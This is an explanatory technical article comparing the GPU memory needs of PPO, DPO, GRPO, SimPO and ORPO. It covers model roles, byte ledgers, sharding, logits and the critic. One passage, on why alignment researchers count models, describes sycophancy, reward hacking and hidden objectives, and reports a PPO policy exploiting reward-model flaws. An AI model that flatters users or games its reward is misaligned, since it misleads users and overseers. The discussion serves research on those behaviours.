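# The memory footprint of PPO, DPO and reference-free preference optimization, and whether the cheaper methods reproduce the same behavior

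## The training methods and the models they load

Preference training adjusts a language model toward the responses that people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the internet, and is a large part of how a text predictor becomes an assistant. The methods differ in how many language models they must keep in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) at the same time. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the early chat assistants, needs four in its standard form. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two, and SimPO and ORPO need one.

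Each model that PPO loads has a function in training. Methods that leave one out save memory, but the trained model may behave differently, which matters to anyone running the training to study that behavior.

### Log-probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a response of several hundred tokens that product is too small to compute with comfortably, so training code works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

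$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $T$ the length of the response. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely response. Long responses tend to have lower sums than short ones because they have more terms.

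Nearly all preference training works by raising the sum of token log-probabilities for some responses and lowering it for others. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the reinforcement learning version to a few lines of code that add up a response's token log-probabilities, multiply the sum by a number for how good the response was, and change the weights to increase the result.

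### The three-stage pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three training stages.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses a single model. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the log-probability of those responses. Because SFT teaches only by imitation, it gives the model no information about which of two plausible responses is better.

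To train the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Four ranked responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. They then took an SFT model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to score chosen responses above rejected ones.

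To get from scores to preferences, the training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w = r(x, y_w)$ and $r_l = r(x, y_l)$ are the scores of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model's loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over the dataset, which is small when chosen responses have a clear lead. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

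The resulting score is a rough proxy for what people want. The contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time.

In the last stage the policy, meaning the language model in training, writes responses to about 31,000 prompts that have no human labels at all. The reward model scores the responses and PPO adjusts the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, express the goal of this stage as a quantity, here called $J(\theta)$, that training should make as large as possible:

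$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ its weights, the numbers that training changes.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the prompts $x$ in the training set and over responses $y$ that the policy itself samples.
- $r_\phi$ is the reward model. Its weights $\phi$ stay fixed during this stage.
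- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was after SFT.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It equals the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$.
- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

If the policy gives a response a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −50, the penalty is $\beta$ times the difference of 10. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the default in Hugging Face's open-source *PPO Trainer*, the penalty lowers the response's score by half a point.

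Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also explain why this stage calls for reinforcement learning. Sampling a token is a discrete choice, so the training code cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights as it would an ordinary loss.

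### The four roles in PPO

*HetRL* (2025), a paper on scheduling this kind of training across mixed hardware, describes one round of PPO as a sequence of jobs. First, the policy (also called the actor) takes a batch of prompts and returns sampled responses, with the log-probability of each token. PPO trains the policy, which is the only one of the four models that the developers want to keep at the end.

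The reference model then takes the prompts and finished responses and computes the log-probability of each token. It generates no text, and its weights stay frozen. The KL penalty is based on the difference between its log-probabilities and the policy's.

The reward model, which is also frozen, receives the same prompts and responses and returns one score per response. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a fixed reward model gives the policy an unchanging target.

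The critic, or value model, takes the same text as input and predicts at every token the reward the whole response will earn, based only on the prompt and the tokens so far. If the critic predicts 1.5 partway through a response and the final score is 2, the policy did better than predicted from that point, and PPO makes the tokens that followed more likely. This difference between the outcome and the prediction is called the advantage, and working implementations compute it with some smoothing across tokens. Besta and colleagues explain that the critic cannot stay frozen because the expected reward depends on the current policy, which keeps changing. PPO therefore trains the critic after each batch to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

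PPO then updates the policy while limiting the size of the step. It divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability at the time of sampling, and clips this ratio. At the default setting in Hugging Face's trainer, moving the ratio more than 0.2 away from 1 in the direction given by the sign of the advantage does not improve the objective further. The sampling probabilities are stored, so computing the ratio does not require a fifth model.

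The models filling the four roles can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters (weights) but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. They started the critic from the reward model's weights. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) kept all four models the same size in *Efficient RLHF*. Memory comparisons between methods usually assume equal sizes, so they overstate PPO's memory use when the reward model and critic are small.

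### Which roles the other methods keep

DPO keeps the policy and the reference model. At each training step, both models compute the log-probability of each response in a preference pair, and DPO applies a classification loss to the four resulting numbers. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the same reward-minus-KL objective, replacing the reward with the policy's log-probabilities measured relative to the reference model's. DPO is an offline method that trains on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, whereas PPO is online and trains on responses the policy generates during training. Besta and colleagues note that DPO therefore cannot directly explore behavior outside its dataset.

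SimPO and ORPO load only the policy. Like DPO, they learn from preference pairs offline, but their losses use only the policy's probabilities, so they need no reference model. ORPO adds a penalty on the rejected response to the SFT loss on the chosen one, and Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* documentation notes that this removes the need for a separate preference stage after SFT. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) incorrectly groups ORPO with DPO in a table as a method that holds a frozen reference model in memory, although the ORPO loss has no reference term.

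GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is online reinforcement learning without a critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average score replaces the critic's prediction. That leaves the policy, the reference model and the reward model. In mathematics and programming, a short program that checks the answer can often replace the reward model, which is why *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a two-model method. The reference model is also optional, since it is needed only for the KL penalty, and Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models switch that penalty off entirely.

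| Method | Policy | Reference model | Reward model | Critic | Models loaded | Training responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | trained | none | none | none | 1 | fixed examples |
| PPO | trained | frozen | frozen | trained | 4 | sampled during training |
| GRPO with a reward model | trained | frozen | frozen | none | 3 | sampled during training |
| GRPO with a program as checker | trained | frozen | none | none | 2 | sampled during training |
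| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | trained | none | none | none | 1 | sampled during training |
| DPO | trained | frozen | none | none | 2 | fixed preference pairs |
| SimPO and ORPO | trained | none | none | none | 1 | fixed preference pairs |

The number of models two methods load is a poor guide to how similar they are. GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty loads as many models as SimPO, but it can reinforce new responses generated during training. The number also doesn't fully determine memory use, because training a model takes several times as much memory as keeping a frozen copy of it.

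### Why alignment researchers count models

Santacroce and colleagues estimated in 2023 that PPO takes more than three times the memory of SFT, and judged it impractical for most practitioners. Alignment researchers outside the large companies often have only a few GPUs, so when they want to know what reinforcement learning does to a model, they often train with DPO or another method that needs less memory. Their results apply to reinforcement learning only if the substitute method also produces the behavior they are studying.

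Four behaviors recur in this work. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken opinion they have just expressed. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Value change is a shift during training in the values a model expresses or acts on. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it. Researchers sometimes train one into a model to test whether auditing methods can find it.

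Replacing PPO with DPO will probably reproduce some behaviors better than others. If the people who labeled the preference pairs favored flattering answers, DPO can learn flattery from the data as PPO can. Reward hacking often depends on search, in which the policy tries many responses and finds one that the reward model scores too highly. An offline method such as DPO doesn't search, so it can learn only the exploits already in its dataset.

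Two versions of PPO can behave differently, so testing only a memory-saving version can miss failures that occur in the standard one. Santacroce and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on StackExchange questions and answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They report that PPO exploited flaws in the reward model and that the policy often learned to repeat its answers. With GPT-4 as judge, the PPO model had an expected win rate of 49.4% against the other models, below the 51.7% of the SFT model it started from. Hydra-PPO, their memory-saving variant in which all four roles share one set of base weights, did not fall into repetition and reached 55.4%. Its reward model was also trained differently, so weight sharing may not be the cause of the difference.

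### Which trainers TRL treats as stable

A small group's choice of method also depends on which software someone maintains. TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is an open-source library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's first major release on March 31, reports 3 million downloads a month. The library now has a stable part, where changes follow published versioning rules, and an experimental part, where Hugging Face warns that anything may change or disappear in any release without notice.

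Version 1.0 of Hugging Face's *TRL* library had stable trainers for SFT, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and RLOO, another critic-free reinforcement learning method. The trainer list in its documentation marks PPO and ORPO as experimental, and neither had become stable as of version 1.12.0, the latest release. Hugging Face says TRL supports SimPO, but the list has no separate trainer for it. KTO, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad instead of from pairs, was a candidate for promotion to stable in March and was in the stable part of the package by version 1.11.0.

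Hugging Face moves a trainer out of experimental status when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, so the label is not a judgment of the algorithm. PPO takes a lot of work to maintain and has lost users to GRPO and DPO. The PPO trainer does work, at least at small scale. In Hugging Face's test on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o mini as judge, the PPO model had a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. The trainer still requires all four models. If the user does not supply a reference model, the trainer copies the policy to serve as one.

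## How many bytes each copy takes

PPO loads four times as many models as SimPO but uses less than four times the memory, because it trains only two of its four models, the policy and the critic. A model in training takes up about eight times as much memory as a frozen copy of the same size, so most of PPO's extra memory goes to the critic.

### Trained and frozen copies

A weight stored as a 32-bit number takes four bytes of memory, and one stored as a 16-bit number takes two. According to *Transformer Math*, EleutherAI's guide to estimating the memory and computation that language models need, most of these models are trained in mixed precision, which combines the two formats.

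A frozen copy is used only for inference, so 16-bit weights are enough. These take 2 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes.

Training needs more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out the cost for Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. For each parameter, the GPU holds:

- the 16-bit weight that the model computes with (2 bytes);
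- the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss (2 bytes);
- a 32-bit master copy of the weight (4 bytes);
- a running average of past gradients, called the first moment (4 bytes);
- a running average of their squares, called the second moment (4 bytes).

The sum is 16 bytes. Adam uses the two moments to give each weight its own step size. The master copy is needed because training changes weights by amounts too small to register in 16 bits. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The optimizer adds each change to the 32-bit copy, where small changes accumulate, and then rounds the result to get the new 16-bit weight.

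Rajbhandari and colleagues point out that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has only 3 GB of 16-bit weights but needs at least 24 GB in training, or 16 bytes per parameter. That figure is still the common convention, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses it too. Engineers call the weights, gradients and optimizer data together the model states.

### The ledger for an 8-billion-parameter model

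If all the models have $N$ parameters, a method with $T$ trained copies and $F$ frozen copies needs

$$M = (16\,T + 2\,F)\,N$$

bytes for its model states. With $N$ at 8 billion, each trained copy takes 128 GB and each frozen copy 16 GB.

| Method | Trained copies | Frozen copies | Model states | Relative to SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reference, reward model | 288 GB | 2.25 |
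| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward model | 160 GB | 1.25 |
| GRPO with a program as checker | policy | reference | 144 GB | 1.125 |
| DPO | policy | reference | 144 GB | 1.125 |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | policy | none | 128 GB | 1 |
| SimPO, ORPO and SFT | policy | none | 128 GB | 1 |

PPO keeps four copies of the model in memory, DPO keeps two and SimPO keeps one, but the ratio of their memory use in bytes is 2.25:1.125:1. PPO needs 160 GB more than SimPO, of which the critic takes 128 GB and the reference and reward models take 16 GB each.

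Dropping the reference model from DPO halves the number of copies but reduces the memory for model states by only a ninth. PPO keeps four copies, and removing the critic saves 44% of that memory. A researcher who wants to keep online reinforcement learning but lacks the memory for PPO therefore saves far more by switching to GRPO, which has no critic, than by reducing the memory used by the frozen models. Storing both of PPO's frozen models in 8-bit form, at one byte per parameter, would save only 16 of the 288 GB.

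### Why published totals differ

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* counts 18 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. For 7-billion-parameter models, this gives 126 GB for SFT, 140 GB for DPO and 280 GB for PPO, compared with 112, 126 and 252 GB under the 16-byte convention. The survey takes the 18-byte figure from Hugging Face's *Efficient Training on a Single GPU*. The two extra bytes correspond to keeping gradients in 32 bits instead of 16.

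The survey's 140 GB figure also covers ORPO, but ORPO has no reference model, so by the survey's own accounting it should take 126 GB, the same as SFT. The survey notes beside the figure that reference-free variants need less. Its 140 GB for GRPO leaves out any reward model, so the figure applies when a program checks the outputs. A learned reward model of the same size would add 14 GB.

Software defaults can also change the total. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the trainer loads a model in 32-bit form if the user gives only its name and sets no precision. Since version 5, Hugging Face's general model library has instead taken the precision from the model's configuration. In 32-bit form, a trained parameter still takes 16 bytes (4 for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the moments) because it needs no separate master copy. A frozen parameter takes 4 bytes instead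 of 2, so the reference model doubles in size.

Other setups use less memory for training. An 8-bit optimizer stores each moment in about one byte, which reduces the total to 10 bytes per trained parameter. Keeping everything in 16 bits, including the moments, reduces it to 8 bytes, but small updates can be lost to rounding because there is no master copy. The table applies these conventions to 8-billion-parameter models.

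| Convention | Bytes per trained parameter | Bytes per frozen parameter | PPO | DPO | SimPO or ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision, 16-bit gradients | 16 | 2 | 288 GB | 144 GB | 128 GB |
| Mixed precision, 32-bit gradients | 18 | 2 | 320 GB | 160 GB | 144 GB |
| Everything in 32 bits | 16 | 4 | 320 GB | 160 GB | 128 GB |
| Mixed precision, 8-bit moments | 10 | 2 | 192 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB |
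| Everything in 16 bits | 8 | 2 | 160 GB | 80 GB | 64 GB |

PPO with everything in 16 bits takes as much memory as DPO with everything in 32 bits, so a comparison between methods means little unless both use the same number formats. When they do, PPO takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much memory as SimPO. Santacroce and colleagues estimate that PPO takes more than three times as much memory as SFT, which is above this range, so their estimate probably includes memory other than model states.

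Units cause a smaller discrepancy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports 119.6 GiB for the model states of an 8.03-billion-parameter model, all in 32 bits. A GiB is $2^{30}$ bytes, about 7% more than a GB, so this is 128.4 GB, which agrees with the ledger.

The sizes of the reward model and critic matter much more. At 16 bytes per parameter for trained models and 2 for frozen ones, InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy would take 2,800 GB and its reference model 350 GB. Its critic and reward model, with 6 billion parameters each, would take 96 GB and 12 GB. The total of 3,258 GB is 3% more than the 3,150 GB that DPO would need for the same policy. If all four models had 175 billion parameters, PPO would need 6,300 GB.

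The common claim that PPO takes twice the memory of DPO therefore holds only if the critic is as large as the policy. Small teams often do use equal sizes, because they start all four roles from the same open model.

### Sharding

None of the methods in the ledger fits on a single 80 GB GPU at 8 billion parameters, so the training has to use several. In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU works on a different part of the batch but keeps a complete set of model states. Sharding removes this duplication by giving each GPU only a part of the set. Rajbhandari and colleagues do this in three cumulative stages, and calculated the memory per GPU for a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs:

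| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Model states per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB |
| Optimizer data | 31.4 GB |
| Optimizer data and gradients | 16.6 GB |
| Optimizer data, gradients and weights | 1.88 GB |

In the last stage, the 64 GPUs together still hold 120 GB. Sharding divides one complete set of model states without shrinking it, so the ratios between the methods stay the same. Spread over four GPUs, the model states take 72 GB per GPU for PPO, 36 GB for DPO and 32 GB for SimPO. PPO therefore needs at least four 80 GB GPUs for its model states, while DPO and SimPO each need at least two. At this size, leaving out the reference model frees 8 GB on each of two GPUs but doesn't reduce the number of GPUs needed.

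Partial sharding changes the ratios, because frozen copies have no gradients or optimizer data to divide. Suppose eight GPUs divide the gradients and optimizer data, but each keeps all the weights. A trained 8-billion-parameter model then takes 30 GB per GPU, which is 16 GB of weights plus an eighth of the other 112 GB. A frozen one still takes 16 GB. PPO therefore needs 92 GB per GPU, DPO 46 GB and SimPO 30 GB, a ratio of about 3.1:1.5:1. As the number of GPUs grows, a trained copy takes barely more memory per GPU than a frozen one, and the ratio approaches 4:2:1. The number of copies is therefore a fair guide to memory per GPU on a large cluster that shards gradients and optimizer data but not weights.

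Dividing the weights as well avoids this but increases communication between GPUs by about 50%, since each GPU has to fetch the parts it lacks. It also complicates online methods. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* warns that its trainers gather the complete weights on one GPU whenever the policy generates responses, which can exhaust that GPU's memory.

*OpenRLHF* (2024) describes a framework that assigns PPO's four models to different GPUs by role, instead of having every GPU share all four. The framework can also move Adam's two moments from the GPUs to the computer's main memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the moments take up 64 GB per trained copy, so the move frees twice as much GPU memory for PPO, which trains two copies, as for DPO, which trains one.

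### Activations

The ledger covers only memory that stays constant throughout training. Each training step also needs temporary memory that depends on the amount of text in the batch. The largest part is usually activations, the intermediate results that each layer computes as text passes through the model. Training has to keep them until it has calculated the gradients. A frozen model can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, so activations mainly increase the memory needed for trained copies.

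Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a GPT-2-like model stores about

$$12 \times \text{hidden size} \times \text{tokens in the batch} \times \text{layers}$$

numbers, where the hidden size is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, they put the memory at 60 GB, more than twice the model states.

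Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory by keeping only some activations, such as the input to each layer, and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, it cuts this memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds about 33% more computation. Hugging Face turns it on by default in all its TRL trainers.

For Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, the formula gives about 13 GB for one preference pair with two responses of 2,048 tokens. This is only a rough estimate because Llama's layers differ from GPT-2's. Storing only the input to each layer takes about 1.1 GB.

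DPO, SimPO and ORPO need about the same memory for activations because they all train the policy on both responses in a pair. PPO stores activations for both the policy and the critic, though not at the same time if the code updates them one after the other. Longer responses increase activation memory, and Cui and Cheng (2025), in *MetroRLHF*, describe memory use during the policy update as prohibitive, especially for tasks with long outputs.

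### The logits tensor

The last layer of a language model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For two responses of 2,048 tokens, stored in 32 bits, the logits take

$$2 \times 2{,}048 \times 128{,}256 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.1 \text{ GB}$$

That is about twice as much as the checkpointed activations of all 32 layers. The gradient of the logits is as large as the logits themselves, and a simple implementation can hold both in memory at once. A batch of four pairs multiplies all these sizes by four.

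Only the policy and the reference model produce large logits tensors. The last layers of PPO's critic and reward model output one number instead of 128,256. The trainer can discard the reference model's logits once it has extracted the log-probabilities of the response tokens, because it computes no gradients for a frozen model.

Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024), in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, attribute 65% of the memory for training Llama 3 8B to the log-probabilities that the trainer computes from the logits. For Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with a vocabulary twice as large, the share is 89%. Both figures are for 16 GPUs that shard the model states, with large batches filling the remaining memory. Sharding reduces the model states from 128 GB to 8 GB per GPU but doesn't shrink the logits for the text on that GPU. On two GPUs with one preference pair each, the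 logits would be small compared with each GPU's 64 GB of model states.

### Chunked losses

Preference training rarely needs the whole logits tensor at once. If $z_j$ is the logit of vocabulary entry $j$, the log-probability of a response token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = z_{y_t} - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

For each position, the trainer needs only the logit of the actual token and the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. A chunked loss computes the logits for one group of positions at a time, keeps those two numbers for each position and discards the rest. With chunks of 256 tokens, the logits take up 0.13 GB at a time instead of 2.1 GB. Smaller chunks save more memory but slow training.

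*Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source implementation from LinkedIn that computes each chunk's gradient in the same pass as the loss, so it never needs the discarded logits again. In one of the paper's examples, the logits for a Gemma model with eight sequences of 4,096 tokens would otherwise take 16.8 GB, even in 16 bits. Wijmans and colleagues instead compute the logits in small blocks in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and recompute them for the gradient. For Gemma 2 2B, this cut the memory for the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training, and the memory for the loss and gradients of the whole last layer from 28 GB to 1 GB.

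Preference losses complicate the single-pass approach. In SFT, the gradient for a token depends only on the model's prediction at that position. In DPO, every token's gradient also includes a factor that depends on how far the chosen response leads the rejected one, which the trainer can compute only after processing both responses. Wijmans and colleagues note that Liger's approach requires any such change to the loss to be written into the GPU code, so preference methods need their own code. LinkedIn's *Liger Kernel* documentation lists versions for DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO and reports memory savings of up to 80%.

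The 80% figure can't apply to the total memory of every run. Chunking doesn't shrink the model states, so a run with 128 GB of them would save 80% only if it had started with another 512 GB of logits. Savings that large require heavily sharded model states or very large batches.

In TRL, a chunked loss is the default for SFT but not for DPO. Hugging Face found that it lowered peak memory by about 30% for SFT of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and by up to 50% on four GPUs with sharding. DPO users can turn on the Liger version, but Hugging Face does not support combining it with precomputed reference log-probabilities, which also save memory.

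Chunking removes memory use that the methods share, so the choice of method makes a larger percentage difference to the total. Suppose DPO and SimPO each use 40 GB for logits. Ignoring other activations, their totals are 184 and 168 GB, so SimPO saves 9%. When chunking removes almost all of the logit memory, the totals return to about 144 and 128 GB, and SimPO saves 11%.

### Fragmentation

A training run can also fail for lack of memory while some of the GPU's memory is free, because the free space is fragmented into pieces that are each too small for the next tensor. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw this happen in extreme cases with more than 30% of memory still available.

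Yang (2026), in *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?*, explains how memory fragmentation arises in PyTorch, the software library that most of this training runs on. When a program frees a tensor, PyTorch keeps the space for reuse instead of returning it to the GPU. In one of Yang's examples, a program creates eight tensors of 16 MiB each, frees them and then creates four of 32 MiB. None of the eight old spaces is large enough, and by default PyTorch cannot join them, so it reserves another 128 MiB. The program then holds 256 MiB, though it never uses more than 128 MiB at a time. If it creates and frees the larger tensors first, it needs only 128 MiB, because PyTorch can split a large space into small ones. A setting called expandable segments lets PyTorch merge neighboring free spaces, but not spaces separated by a tensor still in use.

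PPO is prone to memory fragmentation because it alternates between generating text, scoring it and training, and each job creates tensors of different sizes. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs*, measured the effect with a policy and reference model of 1.3 billion parameters and a critic and reward model of 350 million, using LoRA. With sharding, gradient checkpointing and offloading to main memory all on, PyTorch reserved 11.8 GB, of which 6.2 GB was fragmentation. With all three off, it reserved 18.8 GB, of which only 0.2 GB was fragmentation. In one of the two frameworks they tested, sharding the weights as well as the gradients and optimizer data raised the total from 14.5 to 17.3 GB.

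Most of the fragmentation built up while the models were generating and scoring text, before training began. Zhou and colleagues therefore had PyTorch return its unused memory to the GPU after each phase. Where this helped, it cut memory use by 25% on average and added 2% to the running time. In the fully optimized run, reserved memory fell from 11.8 to 5.9 GB.

DPO generates no text during training, so it avoids the main cause they identified, but it can still reserve much more memory than its tensors occupy. The DPO run in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* had 119.7 GiB in use across eight GPUs and 196 GiB reserved. Part of the gap is probably memory that PyTorch kept after usage peaked during the step. The 119.7 GiB is lower than expected, because a trained copy and a reference model in 32 bits should take about 149.5 GiB together. The difference is almost exactly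 the size of the gradients, so the reading was probably taken between steps, after PyTorch had freed them. Reported memory figures for the same run can therefore differ depending on whether they give memory in use or memory reserved, and on when they were measured.

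## The critic, and reinforcement learning without one

At 8 billion parameters, PPO uses 160 GB more memory than SimPO, and the critic accounts for 128 GB of that difference. The critic helps PPO divide the credit for a response's single score among several hundred tokens.

### What a baseline does

REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning method for language models, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by the response's reward. If all rewards are positive, every update raises the probability of the sampled response, even a bad one, and good responses become more likely relative to bad ones only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward makes the updates less noisy. Responses then become more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it.

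Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math*, shows why this doesn't distort training. If the baseline $b$ does not depend on which token the policy sampled, its average effect on the gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

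PPO's critic is one way to estimate the baseline. GRPO, RLOO and ReMax estimate it without a trained model.

### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO treats each token as a separate decision. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward attached to that token. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, and the earlier tokens carry only their share of the KL penalty. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the change in the prediction at each token and adds a fading share of the changes that follow:

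$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t \qquad\qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and the prediction after the last token is set to 0. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight on later changes shrinks.

Suppose a three-token response earns a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty and $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.6 before the third. The calculation starts at the last token and works backward.

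| Token | Prediction before it | Change $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.756 |

The first token gets the most credit because the response did far better than the critic predicted at the start. Adding each token's advantage to its old prediction gives 0.956, 0.98 and 1, which can serve as the critic's training targets.

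With $\lambda$ at 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction: 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. These values are noisy because they depend on everything the policy happened to write afterward. With $\lambda$ at 0, the advantages are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, which are less noisy but are affected by the critic's errors. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tried four values of $\lambda$ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the reward rose with each increase, up to $\lambda = 1$.

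The choice of $\lambda$ matters more for long responses. For a token 100 positions before the end, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 gives the outcome a weight of 0.6% and leaves the rest to the critic's later predictions. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a rule that moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 as responses get longer. At one of the paper's settings, a 1,000-token response gets a $\lambda$ of 0.998, which gives the outcome a weight of about 14% at the first token.

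### PPO's clipped objective

PPO uses the advantages to update the policy by maximizing

$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response, and the clip function forces the ratio $\rho_t$ into the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.

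The second token in the example has an advantage of 0.48, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If training has already raised the token's probability by 30%, the unclipped and clipped terms are 0.624 and 0.576. The minimum stays at 0.576 even if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero and the token no longer affects the update. If training has instead lowered the probability by 30%, the terms are 0.336 and 0.384. The minimum is now the unclipped term, which still changes with the ratio, so PPO can raise the probability again. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient is zero only when the ratio has fallen below 0.8.

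Lambert points out that the ratio is exactly 1 at the first training step on each batch, and that one to four steps per batch are common. Clipping therefore has little effect in many runs. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and that turning it off slightly improved the reward.

### Why the critic costs so much

The critic uses the most memory of PPO's extra models because it is the only one being trained. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured memory use for a 7-billion-parameter model in *ReMax*. The critic and everything needed to train it used 46% of the GPU memory, close to the 44% in the ledger, and the reward model used 4%.

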